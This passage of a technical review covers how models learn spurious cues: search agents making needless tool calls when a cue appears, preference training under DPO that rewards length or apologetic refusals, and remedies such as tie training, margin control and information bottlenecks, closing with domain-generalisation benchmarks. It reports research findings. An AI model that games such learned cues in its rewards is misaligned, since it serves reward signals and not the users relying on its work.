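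An unnecessary search often doesn't harm the answer, so rewarding correct answers barely discourages it. Accuracy on GSM8K was 84.4% without the web-index cue and 83.0% with it, despite the large increase in searches. A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of this reliance on the cue. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary, the cues changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points.

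The researchers used the instruction about answer tags as the cue and varied its strength by changing the share of questions containing it that were factual. On DeepMath, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when that share was 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. This suggests a threshold, unlike the gradual decline in the digit experiments. However, the model's tendency to search may have changed gradually without affecting which tool it called. Each setting also had only one training run, so where the threshold lies is uncertain.

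#### When the association did not form

Cues related to programming, such as the heading of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues trained models with these cues on the mathematics questions, but the models made few extra Python calls when the cues appeared on factual questions. To explain the difference, they point out that accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

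The programming cues might instead have been too weak, so the researchers swapped them with the search-related cues. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. Search-related cues attached to mathematics questions produced no clear increase in Python calls. A strong association formed only when the model was learning the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool. This resembles how earlier training affects the availability of a cat's or dog's fur colour. The models learned only one of the two tasks well, so the experiment is limited evidence that skill at a task generally makes such associations more likely.

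An agent can also follow a cue in its stored notes without any further training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent that retrieves notes mentioning a microwave and goes to the microwave whether or not the task calls for it. In one of its tests, adding a memory system raised task accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3% but also raised the rate of such spurious reasoning from 10.6% to 39.5%.

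### Cues in preference data

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the model may learn to favour length itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than a fixed reference model does.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose score for an answer is a weighted sum of features. For this model, DPO is equivalent to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature. If a cue differs by +B in a share p of the comparisons and by −B in the rest, its weight changes in proportion to (2p − 1)B, the same expression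 as in the first step of statistical skew.

To find where training settles, they approximate the loss for small score differences. The weights, measured as changes from the reference model, then satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where μ contains the average feature differences, Σ contains the average products of these differences, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The cue generally gets some weight if either of two conditions holds. One is that the cue is on average higher, or lower, in preferred answers. The other is that its differences correlate with those of the features that determine quality, which they call leakage. Both conditions are properties of the training distribution, so more data from the same source does not remove the reliance.

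The word "generally" is needed because the equation describes a regression that aims to score every preferred answer higher than the rejected one by the same margin. The cue gets no weight if the quality features alone can produce that margin, but it can get weight if the difference in quality varies between pairs, even though quality determines every preference.

Suppose the preferred answer leads in quality by 1 in half of the comparisons and by 3 in the other half. Independently, the cue difference is +1 in 90% of the comparisons and −1 in the rest. In units of 2/β, the solution puts a weight of 0.30 on quality and 0.33 on the cue. The model picks the wrong answer whenever the lead in quality is 1 and the cue difference is −1. The max-margin classifier would put no weight on the cue in these data.

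The approximation assumes that β times the score difference is far below 1, but in this example the product exceeds 1 in 95% of the comparisons. The theory is therefore more accurate when the features predict people's preferences only weakly.

### Comparing answers that differ only in the cue

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, built a synthetic model with a separate setting for each source of reliance. Each answer has a hidden quality *q*. Its ten core features are multiples of *q* plus noise, and its ten spurious features are multiples of another hidden number, *g*, plus noise. The model sets

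*g* = *aq* + √(1 − *a*²) *z*,

where *z* is random and independent of quality. When *a* is 1, the spurious features track quality directly. When it is 0, *g* has no relation to quality.

A second setting, *t*, controls how strongly noise in the spurious features correlates with noise in the core features. When the two are correlated, the cue can help a model cancel noise in the core features even if *a* is 0, as in the simulation by Hermann and colleagues.

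The researchers trained with both settings at 1 and tested with both at 0 or both at −1. The design could separate direct tracking from leakage, but the experiments always changed the two settings together, so the results don't show how much tracking and leakage each contributed.

#### How a tie reduces reliance

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. They copy a preferred answer, change the cue in the copy, and toss a coin to decide which of the two to mark as preferred. In the linear model, the core features cancel out, so a tie affects only the weights on the spurious features. Because each version of the cue is equally likely to be marked as preferred, ties push those weights towards zero.

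When two options tie, their invariant features do not differ, so nothing can compensate for a preference based on the cue. This is unlike geometric skew, where the minority examples have invariant features that are unusually clear and can compensate for the cue.

A tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. The researchers therefore select the ties with the largest score differences.

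Adding 500 ties to the linear model's initial 1,000 comparisons raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% when the cue carried no information, but lowered it from 86.0% to 84.2% on the training distribution. With only 100 ties, accuracy was 80.2% when the ties were selected and 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

They repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with 5,000 comparisons per task. In one task, it had to recommend the better of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a hidden random component. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, followed quality with probability 0.85. In the other task, the safe answer to a question was always preferred, and it contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe answer in about 97% of training pairs.

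When the cues' relation to quality was reversed, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ones. On emojis, it was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones. Using all 2,000 available ties raised accuracy to 95.3% on hotels and 75.5% on emojis, but lowered accuracy on the original emoji distribution from 96.1% to 92.6%.

Training with ties sometimes improved accuracy without reducing sensitivity to the cue. When the researchers continued training an existing hotel model with all the ties, its accuracy under reversed cues reached 80.2%, but the average squared score difference between equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8. That difference fell to 0.5 in models trained with ties from the start.

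Making ties requires knowing the cue and being able to change it without changing quality. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier theoretical paper, asked what happens if people can match answers only on a careful judgement of how good the answers look. The reply was that ties can't correct errors in that judgement but can still reduce reliance on simpler signals.

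### Finding cues that nobody planted

To find cues in existing text datasets, *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose surface patterns from training texts without seeing their labels. Each pattern is a short program that returns true or false for any text. A pattern passes the statistical stage only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

A classifier may not use a correlation that exists in the data, so the next stages test whether it does. If the classifier over-predicts the associated label when the pattern is misleading, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and another model checks the edits. The pattern counts as a cause of the predictions if removing it significantly lowers the probability the classifier assigns to that label.

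On MultiNLI, the statistical stage selected ten patterns, including word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. The editing test confirmed that the language model BERT used nine of them, but confirmed only six for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, but the test did not show that either model used it.

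The BERT result adds to the earlier finding of Bell and colleagues, whose statistic provided little evidence that negation words caused the worst group's errors on MultiNLI. A model can use negation as a cue even if other difficulties cause most of that group's errors.

The editing test found no spurious cues among the 13 patterns it could check in film reviews. This is expected, because words that express an opinion are part of what the task measures. The method may also partly explain the result, because an edit that removes a negative word but keeps the review negative has to convey the opinion in some other way.

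The statistical stage also found patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the safety comparisons, and length and formatting were associated with rejected answers in another category. These patterns would be candidates for ties, but nobody in this study tested whether a reward model uses them.

The method can find only patterns that a short program can detect, so it misses many differences in topic and style. Edits can also change more than the intended pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

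### Which parts of the skew theory carry over

The early push that causes statistical skew carries over directly to preference training with a linear model. If training starts from the reference model, ties cannot prevent this push, because the model initially scores the two answers in each tie equally. Ties begin to counteract the cue only after the model has started to use it.

None of these language-model experiments isolated statistical skew by duplicating majority examples while keeping the set of distinct examples fixed. The preference models made one pass over their data, and the search agents trained for only 30 steps, so slow correction of an early preference could have contributed. The researchers did not vary training time to test this.

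Geometric skew has not been tested in any of these settings. In the label-generated text tasks, 20% of the labels are wrong, and a linear classifier on 768 numbers could not fit all of the texts, of which there are at least 70,000, so the ratio k is undefined. A direct test would use correct labels, remove the cue, and measure whether the norm needed to fit the texts grows with the number of texts.

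The same small classifier also prevented the failure that occurs in IRM when a model can fit every training example, so IRM's success on these texts may not extend to language models whose weights all change during training. The text experiments also varied only one cue at a time between two environments, so they did not test a pseudo-invariant combination of several cues.

Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory because the model's actions determine which examples it learns from. When the cue appeared on every factual question and on no mathematics question, the training set also had no minority group of exceptions to this pattern. The drop in the cue's effect between 80% and 70% shows that exceptions matter, but the experiment did not separate the effect of their number from that of their share, or measure how hard they were to fit.

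## Trials of training methods meant to remove the reliance

If a proposed cause makes a network rely on a cue, removing that cause should raise its accuracy on the minority group. But most remedies change several things at once, so an improvement doesn't by itself identify the cause.

### Demanding larger margins from the minority

Geometric skew arises because the invariant features can fit the minority group with a smaller weight norm than they need for the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues propose making the minority artificially harder to fit. Their balanced max-margin classifier is the weight vector of norm 1 that maximises

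min( smallest majority margin, c × smallest minority margin ),

where c is a constant below 1. They proposed this method without testing it, and it requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

The weight the classifier gives the cue depends on c. In the earlier worked example, the majority point in the positive class was (1, 2) and the minority point was (5, −2), and the max-margin classifier weighted the invariant feature and the cue equally. With c = 0.5, the cue gets half the weight of the invariant feature, and with c = 0.2 it gets none. With c = 0.1, the cue's weight is −0.23 times that of the invariant feature. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend an "appropriately small" c, but one that is too small makes the classifier use the cue in reverse. The best value in this example is 0.2, which equals k, the ratio of the two norms.

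Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, give a loss function that leads to the same kind of classifier. For an example in group g with margin m, the loss is

ω_g · ln(1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g m)).

For linear models on separable data, only the multipliers Δ_g provably affect the classifier that training converges to. The weights ω_g and the offsets ι_g leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Setting Δ to c for the minority and to 1 for the majority produces the balanced classifier.

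Early in training, however, the same multipliers reduce the minority's influence. When all scores are zero, a multiplier of c has the same effect on the gradient as giving each minority example a weight of c. After the first step on the four-point data with a 90% majority and B = 1, the ratio of the cue's weight to the shape's weight is 0.96 with c set to 0.2, compared with 0.80 without the multiplier. A correction for geometric skew can therefore make statistical skew worse at first. Kini and colleagues use the offsets to counteract this early effect.

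### Discarding majority examples

Another way to reduce geometric skew is to discard majority examples until the groups are the same size. In the earlier example with uniformly distributed shapes, the least clear of four minority examples had an average value of 1.8, while the least clear of thousands of majority examples had a value close to 1. If only four majority examples remain, the least clear of them also averages 1.8, so neither group is systematically easier to fit. However, this makes the training set much smaller. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of its 4,795 training images.

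Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data lowers worst-group error when the majority's extremes reach much further than the minority's, the same condition that makes the max-margin classifier converge to the spurious one. They also prove that for classes of unequal size with uniform distributions, discarding data has a fixed positive chance of doing worse than keeping it.

In their experiments on images, they discarded data only when fitting the last layer, following Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The procedure is to train a network as usual, freeze everything except the last linear layer, and refit that layer on data with groups of equal size. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and CelebA, where it is gender.

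| Last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63 | 89 | 36 | 95 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 88 | 93 | 83 | 91 |
| Ordinary training, four directions | 66 | 88 | 40 | 95 |
| Refitted on balanced data, four directions | 89 | 94 | 83 | 90 |

Refitting changes only the last layer, so the frozen part of the network must already contain enough information to classify the minority groups well. This suggests that the network had learned the invariant feature but that its last layer weighted it badly. The results with four directions are stronger evidence, because refitting helps just as much when the last layer receives only the four combinations of features that vary most.

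These results don't show that geometric skew was the cause. Equalising the groups also removes statistical skew, which alone could have made a last layer that had not converged weight the features badly. A better test would keep all the examples, only reweight them, and train the last layer to convergence. That would remove statistical skew but leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, so any remaining gap would be evidence of geometric skew.

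The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned the invariant features then. Refitting the last layer cannot recover a feature that the rest of the network does not extract.

### Weight decay and copies of the minority

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest two remedies for statistical skew. One is to sample minority examples more often, which removes the skew in the same way as giving both groups equal weight in the loss. The other is weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, which doesn't require group labels. They argue that weight decay makes gradient descent converge to the max-margin classifier exponentially faster.

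Weight decay has a limitation that the four-point data make visible. With the penalty (λ/2)(*w*² + *v*²) added to the exponential loss, training quickly reaches a minimum, but that minimum is not the max-margin classifier. The majority margin *a* and the minority margin *b* at the minimum satisfy

*a* e^*a* = 2p/λ and *b* e^*b* = 2(1 − p)/λ.

For p = 0.9 and B = 1, this gives the following ratios of the cue's weight to the shape's weight.

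| Penalty λ | Cue's weight relative to shape's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 |

These ratios are close to those that unpenalised training reaches after time 1/λ. The penalty must be extremely small to bring the cue's relative weight near zero.

Weight decay can have a larger effect in networks than in linear models. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on images of digits, 97.5% of which had the colour assigned to their class, and tested it on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. Test accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7%, depending on the strength of the weight decay. Puli and colleagues found that a linear model trained on their data still relied on the spurious cue when they added weight decay. If their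 theorem applies to that model, faster convergence to the max-margin classifier would not have helped.

Oversampling has more evidence on real benchmarks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared state-of-the-art methods of the time with balancing classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples. The simple balancing methods performed as well as the others, trained faster and had no additional settings to tune.

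They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing among trained models than during training. This fits the theory that the benefit of reweighting fades as a model approaches its max-margin limit, since someone with group labels can stop training before that happens. The finding also fits Sagawa and colleagues' earlier result that group weighting helped small models but not models large enough to memorise every exception.

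### Limiting the size of margins

Equal margins rule out the cue in Puli and colleagues' linear task when there are fewer features than examples, so they looked for losses that discourage large margins. They tested four, three of which they designed themselves. With L(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)) for the logistic loss and σ for the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the losses are:

- **Damped:** L(m · (1 − σ(m/T)))
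- **Stitched:** L(m) up to a threshold u, and L(2u − m) above it
- **Log penalty:** L(m) + λ ln(1 + m²)
- **Squared penalty:** L(m) + λm²

The squared penalty is an older method called spectral decoupling. Its inventors proposed it for a different reason, which was that a feature learned early can reduce the gradient available for learning other features.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments involves deciding whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is whether the comment mentions any of eight demographic identities. They compared the losses with two methods that each train a model twice. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that the first model gets wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to guess the groups, then trains a second model to represent examples of one class similarly across groups.

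The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. For the first figure in each cell, the researchers chose settings and stopping times using group labels in the validation data, and for the second they used class labels only.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 → 57.5 | 70.8 → 69.1 | 60.1 → 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 → 53.3 | 71.7 → 71.7 | 69.9 → 53.4 |
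| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 → 67.8 | 68.0 → 60.0 | 68.8 → 61.4 |
| Damped | 79.4 → 70.8 | 78.6 → 74.8 | 69.6 → 65.6 |
| Stitched | 81.1 → 76.7 | 75.9 → 74.5 | 67.8 → 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 → 74.2 | 78.2 → 77.9 | 68.4 → 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 → 70.3 | 80.5 → 78.7 | 69.9 → 67.8 |

All four losses beat ordinary training in every column. Their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels, where Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Ordinary training lost 15 points on CelebA when the researchers tuned it without group labels, which supports Idrissi and colleagues' finding about model selection.

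It is less certain that equal margins caused these gains. The networks have far more weights than training examples, and in that case the theorem allows classifiers that have equal margins and still use the cue. The researchers also used separate settings for each class because the classes were unequal in size, so some of the gain may come from correcting that imbalance. Lim and colleagues showed earlier that, under squared loss, the squared penalty does not change a linear network's decision boundary.

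### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can matter as much as the choice of method. Puli and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points by changing the learning rate and weight decay. The best run used the larger values of both, and its best model had a loss of about 0.4 in each group. They suggest that large values make training too unstable for the margins to grow, so ordinary training acts much like training with their own losses.

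Barsbey and colleagues tested a range of learning rates, usually training until the network fitted every example. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. On the coloured digits, a ResNet-18 scored 68.3% at the worst rate and 91.5% at the best, while a simple fully connected network ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%. A transformer's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

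In their explanation, the network follows the cue early in training. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. The loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to the score, while the loss on a right answer shrinks exponentially. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, with a margin of −1, and the rest have a margin of 1. The exceptions then account for 10% of the total loss. If the margins are −5 and 5, they account for 95%. A large learning rate would therefore act like oversampling the exceptions, without anyone having to identify them.

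This calculation shows only that the exceptions dominate the loss. The network could respond by memorising them, as it does in other experiments. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates instead disrupt the parts of the network that encode the cue, which small updates leave intact. In their experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. But the learning rate affects many other aspects of training, so this correlation is suggestive at best.

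They also tested the idea that large learning rates equalise margins, by dividing the average loss on majority examples by the average loss on exceptions. If the idea were right, this ratio should be closer to 1 at high rates. Instead, it fell from 0.0039 at a low rate to 0.0034 at a high one on the coloured digits, and from 0.0095 to 0.0000074 on images of two digits, where the brighter digit was the cue. This counts against the idea but isn't conclusive, because the ratio can also move away from 1 when a network multiplies all its scores by the same number, which changes neither its decisions nor its relative reliance on the cue.

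On the coloured digits, other methods came close to the accuracy of a large learning rate. The best learning rate gave 92.2%, the best momentum 91.2%, and the best version of focal loss, which emphasises hard examples, 91.8%. Combining a large learning rate with weight decay gave 94.3%. On images that paired a CIFAR-10 photograph with a digit as the cue, focal loss gave only 40.4%, while the learning rate gave 47.5%. Barsbey and colleagues' stronger claim is that a large learning rate also makes networks easier to compress.

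### Compressing the representation

Pseudo-invariant features need a different remedy because they pass IRM's comparison of the training environments. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that IRM's constraint can also accept an ordinary spurious cue if the invariant feature fully determines the label.

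In their example, shape and background are each 0 or 1, the label equals the shape, and the background matches the label at a different rate in each environment. Any classifier whose weight on the shape is larger in absolute value than its weight on the background makes no errors in any training environment. If the loss counts errors, all these classifiers satisfy the constraint, and adding environments doesn't rule any of them out.

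Ahuja and colleagues narrow the choice of classifier with an information bottleneck, a preference for representations that keep little information about the input. A score that depends only on the shape takes two values and carries 1 bit if both animals are equally common. A score that also depends on the background takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits if the background matches the shape 90% of the time. Preferring less information therefore selects the classifier that ignores the background.

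IB-IRM combines this preference with the IRM constraint, while IB-ERM adds it to ordinary training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM works for linear classification, whether or not the invariant features determine the label, under assumptions about which feature values can occur. The invariant features must cover the same range of values in training and at test time. Otherwise no method can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well.

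#### The three-term objective

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, propose a related method called IIB, aimed at both pseudo-invariant features and geometric skew. It looks for a representation Z of the input X that maximises

I(Z, Y) − λ · I(Y, D | Z) − β · I(X, Z),

where Y is the label, D is the environment, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalises representations for which knowing the environment would still help predict the label. If that term is zero, the expected label given Z is the same in every training environment, as IRM requires. The third is the information bottleneck.

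Neural networks can't calculate these quantities directly, so IIB trains three parts together. An encoder turns each input into a mean and a spread, then draws a random representation from that distribution. One classifier predicts the label from the representation, with loss L_i, and another also receives the environment, with loss L_d. The encoder and the first classifier minimise

L_i + β L_z + λ (L_i − L_d),

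while the second classifier minimises L_d. The difference L_i − L_d estimates how much the environment adds. L_z measures how far the encoder's distribution for each input departs from a fixed reference distribution, which limits how much the representation can reveal about the input.

#### Two synthetic trials

Li, Shen and colleagues tested IIB on ten classes of digits, each assigned its own colour. Every digit had its class's colour in one training environment, while in the other 90% did and the rest had random colours. At test time, all the colours were random.

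They also used CIFAR-10 photographs with crossed coloured lines that matched the class half the time in training, as in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues. The test photographs had no lines. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on held-out images from the training distribution and then on the test images.

| Method | Coloured digits | Crossed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 95.4 → 11.2 | 90.1 → 65.6 |
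| IRM | 97.6 → 58.0 | 63.8 → 42.7 |
| IB-ERM | 97.6 → 58.5 | 83.9 → 69.7 |
| IB-IRM | 97.5 → 71.8 | 81.6 → 65.8 |
| IIB | 98.1 → 74.2 | 92.9 → 71.0 |

On the digits, ordinary training did little better than guessing, so the model must have relied almost entirely on colour. IRM and the bottleneck helped about equally, and combining them helped more. IIB beat IB-IRM by 2.4 points, which is less than the 4.8-point uncertainty in IIB's result.

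The trial with crossed lines gives weaker evidence of reduced reliance. IIB had the highest test accuracy, partly because it classified photographs better to begin with. Its accuracy fell 22 points between the two sets of images, about as much as that of IRM (21) and ordinary training (25), while IB-ERM's fell only 14. The paper describes one rule for placing the lines and no difference between environments, so there was no change in the cue for IRM to detect.

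The paper also reports a test accuracy of 69.52% (uncertainty 0.80) without the invariance penalty and 66.93% (uncertainty 0.33) without the bottleneck penalty. It gives exactly these figures for both tasks, although one involves digits and the other photographs. The figures for at least one task are probably a copying error, so the comparison can't establish how much each penalty contributes.

#### Does less information mean more invariance?

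Li, Shen and colleagues argue that a representation containing two features carries at least as much information about the input as one containing either feature alone, so penalising this information should remove unnecessary features. But the penalty doesn't determine which feature to remove. A two-valued cue carries at most one bit. A representation that determines two equally common labels carries at least one bit, and more if it keeps details of the animal's shape. The penalty therefore never favours the invariant feature over such a cue, and the other two terms of the objective have to do so.

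Those terms can also favour the cue. Suppose a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time, in both training environments. Shape and colour each take one bit to store, and once either is known, the environment gives no further information about the label. Colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape only 0.19, so the objective ranks colour above shape for every λ and β. IIB therefore does not protect against pseudo-invariant cues in general. It can help when the invariant feature is the better predictor, which the argument for IIB assumes.

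They also mistakenly list a "feature causing geometric skews" alongside invariant, pseudo-invariant and other spurious features, as though it were a separate part of the input. Geometric skew is a property of a training set, so the same background can produce a large skew with four minority examples and almost none with 99. A training set with geometric skew can also contain a pseudo-invariant cue, so these are not alternative types of feature.

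### Modelling the whole input

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns the probability of an input given each label, then combines it with how common each label is to choose the most probable label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reasoned that such a model can't stop learning once it has found the spurious cue, because it has to model the entire input.

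For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each followed a class marker. To classify a comment, they chose the marker that made it most probable.

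Every model was trained from scratch, and no group labels were used, even for tuning. The table gives average accuracy on the original distribution, then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. The second method balances the classes but not the groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8, 32.2 | 92.4, 50.5 | 90.6, 53.3 |
| Class balancing | 90.8, 31.6 | 94.1, 68.9 | 90.1, 58.1 |
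| Generative classifier | 96.8, 79.4 | 91.2, 69.4 | 79.8, 61.4 |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the baseline is unusually weak. Chaudhuri and colleagues' network, pretrained on ImageNet and trained in the ordinary way, scored 63% on the worst group. On CelebA, class balancing did almost as well as the generative classifier. The margin-control losses have separate settings for each class, which could likewise have produced part of their gain on CelebA. On CivilComments, the generative classifier had better worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was 11 points lower.

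Li, Kumar and Pathak found evidence against two simpler explanations. On CivilComments, they trained the same architecture with the class marker at the end of the comment, so that it learned to model the text and then predict the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% it reached when trained only to predict the label. On Waterbirds, larger networks trained in the ordinary way didn't do better, so the diffusion model's size probably doesn't explain its advantage.

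Measurements during training on CivilComments support the paper's explanation. The ordinary classifier's gradients on majority examples soon fell almost to zero, as they do in the theory of statistical skew. The generative classifier's gradients stayed similar for majority and minority examples, and grew slightly. Diffusion models still take too much computation to be practical classifiers, because they have to process many noisy copies of each image for every possible label.

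Generative classifiers aren't always more robust than discriminative ones. In a simulation, Li, Kumar and Pathak gave each example an invariant feature equal to the label plus noise, a two-valued cue that matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 pure noise features. They compared logistic regression with LDA, a simple generative classifier that Hermann and colleagues used as the baseline in their simulations. When the invariant feature's noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the cue with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. At a standard deviation of 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both the original distribution and the minority group.

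The change follows from LDA's formula, which weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the cue contributes 5% as much to the score as the invariant feature does at the lower noise level and 80% as much at the higher one, whatever the cue's size. At the higher level, LDA would classify about 63% of the minority correctly, compared with 95% using the invariant feature alone.

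Minimising squared error gives the same boundary as LDA when the classes are equally common and examples outnumber features, so this resistance to large cues doesn't require a model of the input. The simulation therefore compares logistic loss with squared loss as much as it compares ordinary with generative classification. The matched text models are better evidence that modelling the input helps.

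## Datasets whose distribution shifts were not planted

In a planted-cue experiment, the researchers know which feature changes between training and test. Data from different hospitals or cameras vary in many ways at once, and usually nobody has recorded which differences are related to the label. Planted-cue experiments can predict failures on such data only if the same kind of change happens there.

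### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Wildlife cameras can produce both correlation shift and diversity shift. Terra Incognita is a dataset of wildlife photographs from cameras at fixed locations, and researchers usually train on three locations and test on a fourth. A diversity shift occurs when the test photographs contain something absent from the training data, such as a hillside visible only at the fourth location. A correlation shift occurs when features found in both sets, such as daylight and darkness, go with different animals in each. This would happen if the training cameras photographed bobcats mostly by day and other animals mostly at night, while the test camera photographed bobcats mostly at night.

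Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Hospitals prepare and scan slides differently, so a new hospital's images may have colours that no training image had, which is a diversity shift.

In some medical datasets, the spurious cue is known. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so the undiagnosed patients a model would need to identify don't have one, and the correlation between tube and label doesn't hold for them.

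*OoD-Bench* (2022) measured the two kinds of shift in existing datasets and compared methods on benchmarks dominated by one or the other. Methods that were strong on one kind had limitations on the other.

The theorems on geometric and statistical skew concern correlation shift. They assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, and an unfamiliar camera angle or heavy motion blur breaks that assumption. A model can then misread the animal's shape even if it ignores the background. A drop in accuracy at a new location alone is therefore not evidence that the model relies on a spurious cue. Unfamiliar inputs could also account for some of the gap that Lynch, Kaddour and Silva found after removing the spurious correlations they could think of.

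### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several environments and predicting well in a new one. They had tested these methods with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods. DomainBed withholds each environment in turn, trains on the others and averages the accuracy on the withheld ones. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best methods.

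The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also compares ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM averaged 81.9%, and the published results, which could come from a different method for each dataset, averaged 81.6%. ERM scored higher on three datasets and lower on PACS, where it reached 85.5% against 87.8%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

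#### Why model selection matters

Training a network produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and stopping time. Someone has to choose among them without seeing the test environment, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. DomainBed offers three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments.
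- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds a whole training environment at a time and picks the settings that do best on it.
- **Test-domain validation** uses examples from the test environment, which would not be available in practice.

On Colored MNIST, test accuracy depends heavily on the rule for choosing a model. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose the third environment is the test set, and the rule must choose between a model that uses only the digit and one that uses only the colour. The digit model is 75% accurate in every environment.

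| Selection rule | Digit model's validation score | Colour model's validation score | Test accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 75% | 85% | 10% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 75% | 85% | 10% |
| Test-domain | 75% | 10% | 75% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests each candidate on an unseen environment, but it still selects the colour model because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments. Even if a training method produces a good digit model, this selection rule can discard it.

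Adding an environment helps only if the correlation is reversed in it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that worst-environment accuracy was far below the median when the extra environment had a weaker correlation in the usual direction, but much closer to the median when the extra environment had the correlation reversed.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol because the task's definition doesn't address pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test environment, and because the protocol uses a single test environment at a time. Pretraining also makes results from different years harder to compare. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that benchmark results have improved dramatically, but that it is unclear whether the methods improved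 or only the pretrained networks they use.

### A gain of 63 points that shrinks to 1.7

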